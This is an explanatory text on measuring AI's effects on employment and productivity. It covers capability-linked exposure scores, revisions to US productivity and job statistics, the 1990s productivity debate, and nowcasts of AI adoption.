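An economist who scored the occupations when A came out would call support agents highly exposed and accountants slightly exposed. Comparing employment before A with employment after B, she would find that both occupations had lost 8% of their jobs and conclude that exposure to AI made no difference. If she instead updated the scores as capability changed, she would compare the changes between A and B. Accountants' exposure rose by 60 points and their employment fell by 6 points, while support agents' exposure rose by 30 points and their employment fell by 3. The extra 30 points of exposure went with 3 extra points of job losses, which is the true effect.

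The formula needs a difficulty score for every task, and nobody has tested models on most of them. O*NET lists 19,281 tasks, while GDPval, OpenAI's test built from office work, has 1,320. Using a single scale also assumes that a model that can do a task of difficulty 150 can do every easier task, but AI's abilities are uneven. And the weights come from jobs as they were before AI. If support agents now spend most of their time on unusual complaints, their remaining work is less exposed than the formula suggests.

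### Delay, anticipation and shocks

In the example, employers react as soon as a model comes out. Suppose instead that the effect of A arrives only when B is released. Employment would then be 100 in both occupations after A, and 95 for support agents and 98 for accountants after B. Between the releases, accountants' exposure rose more but they lost fewer jobs, so the estimated effect of AI on employment would be positive. A delay can reverse the sign of the estimate if it is as long as the gap between releases, and major releases are now only months apart.

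Researchers can allow for this delay by using exposure from an earlier date, but they have to guess how much earlier, and the right lag probably differs between a software firm and a hospital. Data on adoption would help. As a rough check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped US states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. But the heavy-use states may differ in other ways, such as being richer or having more technology firms.

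Employers can also act too early. If accounting firms expect B and stop hiring before it arrives, accountants' employment may already be at 92 after A. It then stays flat when B comes out, while support agents' employment falls 3 more points, and the regression again estimates the wrong sign. A firm might also cut jobs because of an AI system that never works as promised.

A boom that adds 5 points to employment in both occupations between the two releases doesn't bias the estimate, because the difference between the occupations stays the same. But if a change in tax law removes another 3% of accountants' jobs in the same period, the estimated effect of AI doubles. Correcting this requires data on other occupations with similar exposure and no link to tax law, rather than more data on the same two.

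### A study of three generations of AI

Very few labour-market studies let exposure to AI change as the models change. The most developed is by Dominski and colleagues, including Lee from the position paper discussed earlier. They first posted it in July 2025, and the November 2026 version uses data up to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate.

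Dominski and colleagues use ratings by language models instead of a difficulty threshold. One model split the O*NET tasks into about 99,000 smaller ones. For each of four generations of AI, three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged how much time AI could save on each smaller task, whether it could finish the task alone, and whether people would keep an advantage. To allow for the delay between release and adoption, the researchers date each generation from when they think its use at work took off.

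| Stage | First release | Use at work takes off | Average exposure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine learning | – | – | 12 |
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| Agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

The main comparison tests whether three-year changes in employment were worse in occupations whose exposure rose more from the first stage to the last. A second design gives each occupation its score for the current stage and follows it quarter by quarter. The table shows the change in the number of workers under 30 for each standard deviation of exposure. In the three-year comparisons, one standard deviation is about 12 points, roughly the gap between office support jobs and computer jobs.

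| Comparison | Change in workers under 30 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, ending before ChatGPT | −0.7% | 2.1 |
| Three years to the last quarter of 2025 | −3.2% | 2.7 |
| Three years to the first half of 2026 | −8.2% | 1.9 |
| Quarter by quarter, 2023 to mid-2026 | −5.1% | 2.1 |

Total employment in exposed occupations fell by a statistically insignificant 1.9%. Since workers under 30 hold about a quarter of these jobs, an 8% fall among them would by itself lower the total by about 2%. A study of total employment could therefore find no significant effect even when a study of young workers finds a large one, as the Yale and Canaries results suggest.

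The fall was about 10% among young workers without a degree and too small to distinguish from zero among graduates. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the estimate, while computer occupations, whose exposure rose most, account for only 2%. These results differ from the usual account of which young workers are losing out. About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose only slightly, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held up or grew. If an ageing population raised the demand for nurses, some of that share has nothing to do with AI.

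Here too, controlling for how much people in each occupation work from home reduces the estimate, from 8% to between 4% and 6%. In one version it is no longer statistically significant.

### Did following capability help?

When Dominski and colleagues replaced their new score with the older, fixed one by Eloundou and colleagues, the fall among young workers was 10% instead of 8%. The results were similar because new models have raised exposure without changing the order of occupations much. The rise in exposure up to reasoning models has a correlation of 0.98 with the rise up to agents. Reversals like the one in the invented example, where accountants catch up with support agents, have been rare, at least in the models' ratings.

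This supports older studies, whose scores still rank occupations in roughly the right order. It also limits what a capability-linked design can add. If every new generation affects the same occupations most, the design can identify AI's effect only from timing, by checking whether employment in those occupations falls faster after each advance. There have been only three advances, and each affected every occupation at once, so the 451 occupations are not independent tests.

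The evidence on timing is weak so far. In the quarterly design, the estimate was −3.5% before reasoning models took off and −4.4% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. The three-year estimate jumped from −3.2% to −8.2% when the end point moved by one quarter, into the period when agents spread. But that change is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, and hiring rarely changes so much in three months. Dominski and colleagues say two quarters of data can't separate the effect of agents from other changes in early 2026.

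The ratings may also reflect hindsight. The language models that judged what chatbots could do in 2023 ran in 2026, and may have learned from texts about which jobs had since declined. The older scores gave a similar result, which suggests that hindsight didn't create the main finding. But this can't show that the size of each step is right, and the three raters disagreed most about how much agents had added.

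Actual test results would be a better basis for those steps. For 50 large occupations, researchers could build sets of graded tasks like the one suggested earlier for customer support, and record when AI became able to do each type of work. They would look above all for pairs of occupations whose exposure was similar until a particular model release and then diverged. Researchers would learn more about AI's effects from these pairs than from another quarter of data on occupations whose exposure always changes together.

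An event that affects access to a model unevenly would be even more informative. Hua studied such an event, a 19-day interruption in access to Claude Fable 5, but it was far too short to affect hiring. With a longer interruption, or a model that reached some countries a year before others, researchers could compare the same occupation with and without the newer AI.

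## How far can the first official figures on productivity and jobs be trusted?

Much of the argument about AI and the wider economy depends on national statistics, which change after publication. The November 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. The next edition, on 8 December, raised that figure to 4.9%. The estimate for manufacturing changed from growth of 0.3% to a fall of 0.5%.

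### Keeping the old figures

A statistic downloaded today is normally the latest version, or vintage, and includes corrections made after it was first published. To judge whether a past forecast was sensible, we need the figures the forecaster could see. The economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a real-time data set for this purpose at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and described it in a 2001 article. Each column lists the estimates available on one publication date, and each row shows how the estimate for one quarter changed. ALFRED, an online archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stores old vintages of many more series.

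BLS publishes three regular estimates of each quarter's productivity growth. The first comes within 40 days of the quarter's end, the second about 30 days later, and the third about 60 days after that. The early estimates rely partly on projections because many reports on output have not arrived. BLS says the third estimate has differed from the first by between −1.0 and +1.4 percentage points about 80% of the time. With a first estimate of 3.6%, there was therefore about an 80% chance that the third would be between 2.6% and 5.0%. The second estimate is already near the top of that range, and the third is due on 4 February 2027.

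Quarterly growth is volatile partly because BLS states it at an annual rate, which makes any error about four times as large. Growth over four quarters is steadier. The December release raised the figure for the year to the third quarter of 2026 only from 2.1% to 2.4%.

The largest revisions to productivity growth estimates come later. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, followed the estimates for every quarter from 2000 to 2015. The first and third estimates differed by an average of 0.86 percentage points, ignoring the sign. The first estimate and the one published five years later differed by an average of 1.64 points, which isn't far below the average growth rate.

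### Why productivity figures change more than output or hours

Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. Suppose the first estimates are 3.0% for output and 1.0% for hours, so productivity grows by 2.0%. Later data then lower output growth to 2.6% and raise hours growth to 1.3%. Each revision is less than half a point, but together they reduce productivity growth to 1.3%, about a third below the first estimate.

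Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, give two reasons why this unreliability is a general problem. First, firms usually use more labour when they produce more, so output and hours rise and fall together and productivity varies less than output. An error of a given size is therefore larger relative to the changes in productivity. Second, revisions to output and hours are less closely related than output and hours themselves, so the revisions cancel out less when productivity is calculated.

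The variance of a difference shows how this works:

Var(output − hours) = Var(output) + Var(hours) − 2 Cov(output, hours).

In this invented example, the first row describes growth rates and the second describes revisions to them, as standard deviations in percentage points:

| | Output | Hours | Correlation | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Revisions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

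The typical revision to output growth is 40% as large as the typical swing in output growth. For productivity, the share is nearly 70%.

The official measure also leaves out government, households and most non-profit organisations, which make up about a quarter of the economy. Glaser and colleagues point out that estimates of output in these sectors change relatively little, so leaving them out makes revisions to the rest more visible.

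### News and noise

Economists distinguish between two kinds of error in a first estimate, noise and news. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, define noise as an error unrelated to the true value, and news as an error unrelated to anything known at the time of publication. If the error is news, the first estimate was the best forecast available, and the revision comes from information that arrived later.

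The distinction affects how we should read a surprising number. Suppose growth varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a first estimate comes in at 5%. If the estimate contains noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best guess of true growth is

2 + 3 × 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 1²) = 4.1%.

If its errors are news, the best guess is 5%, although the truth may still turn out to be quite different.

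Glaser and colleagues checked whether revisions to productivity were related to the first estimate. The early revisions weren't, which is consistent with their reflecting new information. The later ones fit neither the pattern expected from new information nor the one expected from correcting measurement errors. Many of these later revisions come from new methods and definitions, so they partly change what the statistic measures. Goto and colleagues trust early figures less. Their model gives initial estimates relatively little weight compared with revisions published a year or more later.

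### From one quarter to a trend

A year of fast productivity growth may be temporary, even if it is measured perfectly. A government planning its budget needs to know trend productivity growth, the part that lasts, and has to infer it from volatile figures.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that a simple rule, based on a statistical method called the Kalman filter, closely matches how professional forecasters changed their minds:

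new trend estimate = old trend estimate + λ × (latest growth − old trend estimate).

λ is the share of each surprise that forecasters treat as lasting. For annual data, Edge and colleagues use 0.115. If true growth rose permanently from 1.5% to 2.5%, someone using this rule would take about six years to recognise half of the change. A low λ is reasonable because most surprises in productivity are temporary. With a larger λ, forecasters would recognise a real shift sooner but would also react to more false alarms.

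If the trend was 1.5% in 2022, the average of the business cycle before the pandemic, the rule gives an estimate of 1.8% for 2025 using the latest official figures for 2023 to 2025 (2.0%, 3.2% and 2.3%). The figures published before the autumn 2026 update (2.1%, 3.0% and 2.1%) give the same result. Future growth matters much more than this revision. Three more years of 3% growth would raise the estimate to 2.2%, while three years of 1% growth would lower it to 1.6%. The choice of λ matters too, since a value of 0.219, which Edge and colleagues also tried, gives 2.0% for 2025.

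Goto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model and hundreds of data vintages. Revisions and publication delays both added to uncertainty about the trend, but growth in later years was the largest reason earlier estimates changed. Their most striking example comes from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the trend in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Its trend estimate for 2010 began at 1.2%, fell to 0.6%, and jumped to 3.0% in 2021. The official figure for actual growth in 2010 stayed near 3.0% throughout, but the CBO had changed its view of how much of that growth was cyclical.

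### The 1990s, one vintage at a time

People who expect an AI productivity boom often cite the late 1990s, when computers and the internet raised US productivity before the official data showed it. The St. Louis Fed's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) uses ALFRED, an archive of past data releases, to compare three versions of the official figures for 1989 to 1995. Average annual productivity growth over those years was 0.89% in the September 1996 data, 1.40% in the February 2000 data and 1.51% in the June 2026 data.

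The table combines growth figures and long-run forecasts that Edge and colleagues collected. Each column shows the figures and forecasts available at the start of a given year.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 1995 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Growth in 1996 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Growth in 1997 | – | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Growth in 1998 | – | – | 2.1% | 2.8% |
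| Long-run forecast, CBO | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Long-run forecast, White House economists | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Long-run forecast, private forecasters | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

In early 1997, productivity growth seemed to have slowed, but Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, didn't believe it. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) traces his argument through transcripts of the committee that sets US interest rates. He had told its members in December 1995 that "the data are lousy". Firms were buying a lot of computers, and both profits and wages were rising. Yet the labour cost per unit of output was not rising, which is possible only if each hour of work produces more. The official figures also implied that service industries had made no progress in 20 years.

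Two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, examined the productivity figures in 1996 at Greenspan's request. They found no evidence that productivity growth was accelerating. But the published figures showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely to be true. Greenspan's belief that productivity growth had picked up helped him argue against raising interest rates early, since faster productivity growth lets an economy expand more before inflation rises.

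In late 1999, US statisticians began to count business spending on software as investment, which added it to output. This revision supported only part of Greenspan's case, though people often say it proved him right. According to Edge and colleagues, the new methods added 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth in 1987–94 and 0.2 points in 1995–98. This showed that the old figures had been too low, but the larger increase in the earlier years made the acceleration look smaller. The evidence for an acceleration came from ordinary updates and from strong growth in 1998 and afterwards. The estimate for 1996 had already risen from 0.7% to 2.5% before the software change.

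Forecasters barely changed their estimates of trend productivity growth until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. Edge and colleagues show that this was a reasonable response to the data available at the time. The Federal Reserve's staff revised their estimate further, from 0.9% in February 1997 to 3.5% in August 2000. By December 2001, during a recession, they had cut it to about 2% for that year and 1.5% for the next. They were late to recognise the boom and then too quick to think it was fading. In the data available in early 2004, productivity had grown by 4.8% in 2002 and 4.2% in 2003.

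### Why one correct judgment isn't a rule

Officials had made much the same argument in the 1980s. Anderson and Kliesen describe members of the interest-rate committee who pointed to a boom in electronic equipment, repeated what business contacts had told them, and complained that nobody could measure services properly. The staff kept their estimate of trend productivity growth at about 1.25%. In later data, growth averaged 1.4% for the decade, close to the staff's estimate.

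Greenspan's own record was mixed. In March 1993 he said of a pickup in productivity, "I suspect it is basically real." Productivity growth had been strong in 1992, but the later data releases that Edge and colleagues collected showed growth of only 0.5% for 1993.

We remember 1996 because Greenspan, who doubted the official data, turned out to be right. But an official who always assumed that a new technology was raising productivity in ways the data missed would have been wrong for most of the previous two decades. Greenspan's reasoning about profits and costs is still useful because it uses evidence from outside the productivity statistics. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, similarly urges policymakers to look for early signs in businesses as well as in the data. Such signs need the same scrutiny as the statistics, though, and the business stories of the 1980s were misleading.

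### How a benchmark changes the job count

BLS also revises employment figures. The monthly US job count comes from a survey of employers, which is slow to pick up new firms and closures, so BLS uses a model to estimate their effect. In an annual benchmark revision, BLS corrects the count against records that come mainly from unemployment insurance and cover about 97% of jobs.

The two latest corrections with final figures available were large. BLS first estimated that the count for March 2024 was 818,000 jobs too high, then settled on 598,000. For March 2025, the first estimate was 911,000 and the final one 862,000, or about 0.5% of all jobs. These figures are not seasonally adjusted.

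The report that included the second correction also cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). This lowered the average monthly gain from about 49,000 jobs to 15,000.

The revision cut the year's job growth by more than two-thirds but had much less effect on productivity. The 403,000 jobs it removed are about 0.25% of US employment, so if output and hours per job stayed the same, productivity growth over the year would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

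Output and hours also get their main corrections at different times. The benchmark reaches the hours data in the spring, while the 2026 annual update to output came out on 30 September. For much of 2026, productivity figures for 2025 therefore combined corrected hours with output that had not yet been corrected. The update raised output growth for 2025 from 2.5% to 2.7% and left hours growth at 0.4%.

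### Did productivity take off in 2025?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the call-centre and Canaries studies, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible. Ma reports that he combined the lower job count with an early estimate of 3.7% economic growth in the fourth quarter, and put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. An *Economist* article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, also made an estimate before the official data came out, and got 1.9%.

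| Estimate of productivity growth in 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| *The Economist*, before the official data | 1.9% |
| Brynjolfsson, February 2026 | 2.7% |
| BLS, first estimate, 5 March 2026 | 2.2% |
| BLS, before the annual update | 2.1% |
| BLS, after the annual update, 5 November 2026 | 2.3% |

The latest figure lies about midway between the two early estimates. Part of the gap may come from using different measures. The official figures in the table compare the average for 2025 with the average for 2024. In March, BLS also reported that productivity was 2.8% higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, which is close to Brynjolfsson's number. Later that month, BLS cut the fourth quarter's annualised growth from 2.8% to 1.8% (RTTNews, *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4*). That revision alone would lower the year-on-year figure by about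 a quarter of a percentage point.

A take-off in 2025 is hard to see in any of these vintages, because growth was faster in 2024. The latest figures are 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Growth in 2025 was well above the 1.4% of the previous decade, but only slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947.

The most recent quarter looks stronger. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) links the upgrade in productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9% to one in economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Hours worked didn't grow. Even so, productivity grew 2.4% over the whole year, close to the average since 2019.

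The conclusion can depend heavily on which official series is used. Another series, for corporations outside finance, shows that productivity rose 5.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour costs per unit of output fell and profits per unit rose 18.7%. Greenspan cited this sector in the 1990s and might well have seen a boom in these numbers. But the autumn update had just cut the sector's growth for 2025 from 2.9% to 2.1%, while raising the figure for all businesses outside farming.

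### Is AI the cause?

Productivity has grown faster since 2022 than in the years before the pandemic. Economists disagree about whether this will last and how much AI has contributed.

The San Francisco Fed's brief *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, the model puts the probability that the economy is in a fast period at 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. The brief suggests that investment in AI may explain the difference. If workers produce more because firms have bought them better equipment, labour productivity rises but total factor productivity need not.

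When the researchers gave the model only data up to 1997, it also showed rising but uncertain probabilities, with labour productivity again the more optimistic measure. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism, but it is a weak one, because the 1990s are a single case and a temporary upturn could produce the same pattern. They also used revised data for the test, and the signal would probably have been even less clear in the figures available in 1997.

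CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from a Washington research institute, offers a different explanation. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. As they later let the number of workers shrink, output per hour rose without any new technology. The analysis makes three main points:

- None of six measures of AI exposure predicts which industries cut back on labour after 2022, or where productivity growth sped up by 2024. One of the measures uses about two million real conversations with Claude.
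- Industries that had kept the most surplus staff cut back the most, even after allowing for AI exposure.
- Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

The industry result is good evidence that AI wasn't behind most of the speed-up before 2025. It is of little use for judging what came next, because the detailed data end in 2024, before AI agents spread at work. It also can't rule out effects too small to show up in the figures for a whole industry.

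The explanation based on surplus staff also implies that the gains should fade once firms have finished adjusting. Productivity still grew by 2.4% in the year to September 2026, nearly five years after the end of 2021, which is some evidence against that explanation. CSIS argues that a real technology boom should raise output growth, as in the late 1990s, when output grew by about 5% a year. Output grew at nearly that rate in the latest quarter (4.9% annualized), but by only 2.6% over the full year.

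The two analyses also disagree about capital. The San Francisco brief emphasises the surge in AI investment, while CSIS finds that the total capital available to firms grew more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19. Both can be true if investment in data centres rose while other investment weakened, but in that case better equipment is a less convincing explanation for the rise in labour productivity across the economy.

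Some evidence from particular industries does point to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. We would expect to see an effect there first. But the sector also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the surplus-staff explanation could apply here too.

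Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the national pickup in productivity began before generative AI could have caused it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, thinks AI may be starting to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs debatable. He sees a much clearer effect on demand. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, data-centre construction and the related rise in share prices together raised US output by about 0.6%. Data centres alone added only 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Such spending can raise output before the use of AI makes workers more productive.

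Misreading the early figures would be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office began to include a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast in February 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies calculates that if the recent acceleration in productivity proves temporary, the US government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than planned.

### The productivity J-curve

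People who expect a boom can explain why little of it has appeared yet. The Decoder explains that firms adopting a major technology first have to reorganise their work, train people and develop new ways of doing business. Measured productivity falls during this period and rises later, forming a J shape on a chart.

Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and produce 100 units. In the first year with AI, they spend 10 of those hours redesigning their work and produce 90 units. In the second year, they spend all 100 hours on production, and AI lets them make 115 units.

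| | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units produced | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Growth in measured productivity | – | −10% | +28% |

The 10 hours of redesign were an investment, but statisticians usually have no sale or purchase to record. The first year therefore looks worse than it was, and the 28% gain measured in the second year overstates the lasting gain of 15%. If the US has entered what Brynjolfsson calls a "harvest phase", its current growth rate may overstate the new trend.

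The J-curve is hard to test because almost any productivity figure fits it. Weak growth can mean that firms are still investing, and strong growth can mean that the investment is paying off. US productivity growth in 2023, 2024 and 2025 was above the average of the previous business cycle, so the data contain no obvious dip. Growth might have been even faster if firms had not been reorganising, but showing this would require records of how many hours they spent on it.

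In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey described by Fortune (2026), about 750 executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The bank attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". The revenue may come later, but the executives may also have overestimated the gains, as the software developers in METR's first trial did.

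## How is the present estimated before the data arrive?

A government often has to act before the first official figure for a statistic is published. Until then, it can use a nowcast, an estimate of the statistic's current value. The New York Fed's *Just Released* (2016) introduced the bank's nowcast of US output that April. The first official estimate for the second quarter wasn't due until the end of July, and the first quarter's hadn't been published yet either.

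Economists have good nowcasts of output and unemployment, and they can track AI use in a similar way. They can't do the same for AI's effect on jobs, because there will never be an official figure for it.

### From many indicators to one estimate

The usual method is a dynamic factor model, which Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small applied to nowcasting in a 2008 article. When the economy speeds up, sales, production and hiring tend to rise together, so the model treats each of them as a noisy sign of something they share:

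indicator i = λᵢ × f + eᵢ.

Here f is the common factor, roughly the state of the economy. The coefficient λᵢ measures how strongly indicator i moves with f, and eᵢ is whatever affects that indicator alone, such as a strike at one carmaker.

The nowcast changes with every release:

1. Economists fit the model to all the figures available that day. Some series run up to last week, while others stop two months ago.
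2. The estimated factor gives a prediction for output and for each figure still to come.
3. When a figure comes out, they subtract the prediction from it. The New York Fed calls this difference "news", a slightly different use of the word from the one in the previous section.
4. They multiply the news by a weight and add the result to the old nowcast.

Suppose the model predicts 150,000 new jobs and the official report shows 200,000. If the weight is 0.004 percentage points for every thousand jobs, a nowcast of 2.0% growth rises to 2.2%. A report of 150,000 would have left the nowcast at 2.0%, because it already included that prediction.

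Series that follow the factor closely get more weight. But even an accurate series may add little if it arrives after the others.

### How much should one new survey count?

The same logic applies to a single number. Suppose the best current estimate is that 20% of workers use AI, with a standard error of 2 points, and a new survey finds 26%, with a standard error of 3. Each figure gets a weight of one divided by its squared standard error:

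estimate = (20 ÷ 2² + 26 ÷ 3²) ÷ (1 ÷ 2² + 1 ÷ 3²) = 21.8%

standard error = √(1 ÷ (1 ÷ 2² + 1 ÷ 3²)) = 1.7 points.

The estimate moves only 31% of the way towards the new survey's figure, because the survey is less precise than what we already knew. The combined estimate is more precise than either one alone.

This calculation assumes the two errors are independent. If both figures come from similar online panels, they may be wrong in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best estimate is 20.9% and its standard error is almost 2 points, so the second survey adds almost nothing.

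The old estimate also becomes outdated as use changes. If we estimate that use has grown by 2 points since then, with a standard error of 1 point, the starting point should be 22% with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the combined estimate becomes 23.4%.

A difference in definition causes a larger error. If the new survey's question is broader and produces answers 5 percentage points higher for the same behaviour, the comparable figure is 21%, and the estimate should rise only to 20.3%. The standard errors would not reflect this difference.

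### Testing a nowcast without hindsight

A fair test of a nowcast uses only the data as they stood on each past date and compares the resulting estimate with the official figure that followed. In *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026) tested an estimate of the US unemployment rate this way. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes the estimate twice a month, the second time a day or two before the official rate comes out.

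Their model combines 13 series, including claims for unemployment benefit, Google searches about unemployment, job advertisements and consumer surveys. From these it estimates how fast workers are losing or leaving jobs and how fast unemployed people are leaving unemployment. If both rates stayed where they are, unemployment would settle at

separation rate ÷ (separation rate + job-finding rate).

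For example, rates of 1.5% and 33.5% a month give 4.3%. The forecast of the official rate is based on changes in this number.

Brave and colleagues produced a forecast for each month from January 2018 to March 2026, except those in the last quarter of 2025. Errors are in percentage points of the unemployment rate.

| Forecast | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed model | 0.15 | 0.31 |
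| Consensus of economists | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Same rate as last month | 0.30 | 1.13 |

The last column gives large misses more weight, so April 2020 dominates it. Unemployment jumped that month from 4.4% to 14.8%, and that miss accounts for nearly nine tenths of the mean squared error of the "same as last month" forecast. Without it, the forecast's average error would be about 0.19 points instead of 0.30. Brave and colleagues found that their model was significantly better than its rivals for just under two years around the pandemic and about as good in ordinary times.

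The test still involves some hindsight, because old vintages exist for only some of the series and the researchers chose all 13 knowing how the pandemic had gone. The Chicago Fed (2025) began publishing the indicators on 23 September 2025, so their live record is little more than a year long.

The test also shows how much the model depends on official data. With revised data, the model's average error was 0.14 points. Removing the economists' consensus raised the error to 0.18, and also removing the government's figures on benefit claims, hiring and layoffs raised it to 0.27. Using only the remaining series, which were mostly private, the model did worse than the consensus and only slightly better than assuming no change.

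Eight days after the launch, the US government shut down, and BLS cancelled its jobs report for October. According to investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025), the Chicago Fed adjusted its method and estimated unemployment at 4.46% in October and 4.44% in November. BLS later reported 4.6% for November, so that estimate was a little low. BLS never collected the household data for October, so nobody can check the 4.46% estimate.

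### When old relationships stop holding

A nowcast relies on past relationships between indicators, and the pandemic broke many of them. The New York Fed suspended its model in September 2021, after running it for more than five years. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) explain in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* that unprecedented swings in many of the input series had made the model hard to estimate. Keeping a few enormous movements in the data can distort every weight in a model fitted to decades of small ones, but leaving them out discards the most important events of the period.

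The bank relaunched the nowcast two years later. The new version allows some of the model's parameters to change over time, according to Finadium's *New York Fed relaunches “nowcast” model for economic indicators*.

The Chicago model did best in the same period in which the New York model failed. This may be partly because benefit claims record layoffs directly. But economists built the New York model before the pandemic and the Chicago model after it, so the New York model's failure is better evidence of how such models perform when something new happens.

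AI could weaken some of these relationships without producing a dramatic swing that would alert anyone. If people who lose their jobs ask a chatbot about benefits instead of searching Google, the search series will fall even though unemployment hasn't. Employers may also use AI to write and post more advertisements for the same number of jobs.

The Chicago indicators already conflict, for reasons that remain unexplained. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) reports that private data have pointed to rising job separations since the second half of 2024, while public data, especially the low number of benefit claims, have kept the estimate down. One possible reason is that recent graduates often can't claim benefits and white-collar workers with severance pay may not bother. Both groups are among those whose jobs are most exposed to AI, so benefit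 claims may be a poor early warning of its effects.

### Who is using AI now?

The most frequent official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is voluntary. Each year the bureau selects about 1.2 million employers, excluding farms and government, and divides them into six panels. It surveys one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business is asked every 12 weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), puts the average at about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, or roughly one in ten businesses surveyed.

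The Census Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, industry and size. But businesses that don't respond may differ in other ways, and the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) warns that the survey's standard errors don't measure systematic bias.

The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers instead of firms. It questions about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). A survey company recruits them online, so they aren't a random sample, and the researchers weight the answers to match the official household survey. The results also agree with government surveys on matters the sampling didn't target, such as earnings and working from home. People who answer online surveys might still be unusually keen on AI, but the estimate of ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that recruited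 people by postal address and included some without internet access.

A third source is data on business spending. Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and software to businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did so in September 2026. It describes this as a share of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers. They also miss free tools and AI features inside other software.

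| Source | Frequency | Delay | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Every two weeks | About 18 days | 25.0% of firms used AI (to 1 November 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Quarterly | Up to about three months | 45.2% of workers used generative AI (May 2026) |
| Ramp AI Index | Monthly | A few weeks | Over half of customers paid for AI (September 2026) |

The Census figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tabulates each round. The workers' figure comes from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

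These readings can all be right because they measure different things. For example, nine firms might have 5 employees each and not use AI, while a tenth has 455 employees, a third of whom use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of employees work for a firm that uses it, and about 30% of employees use it themselves.

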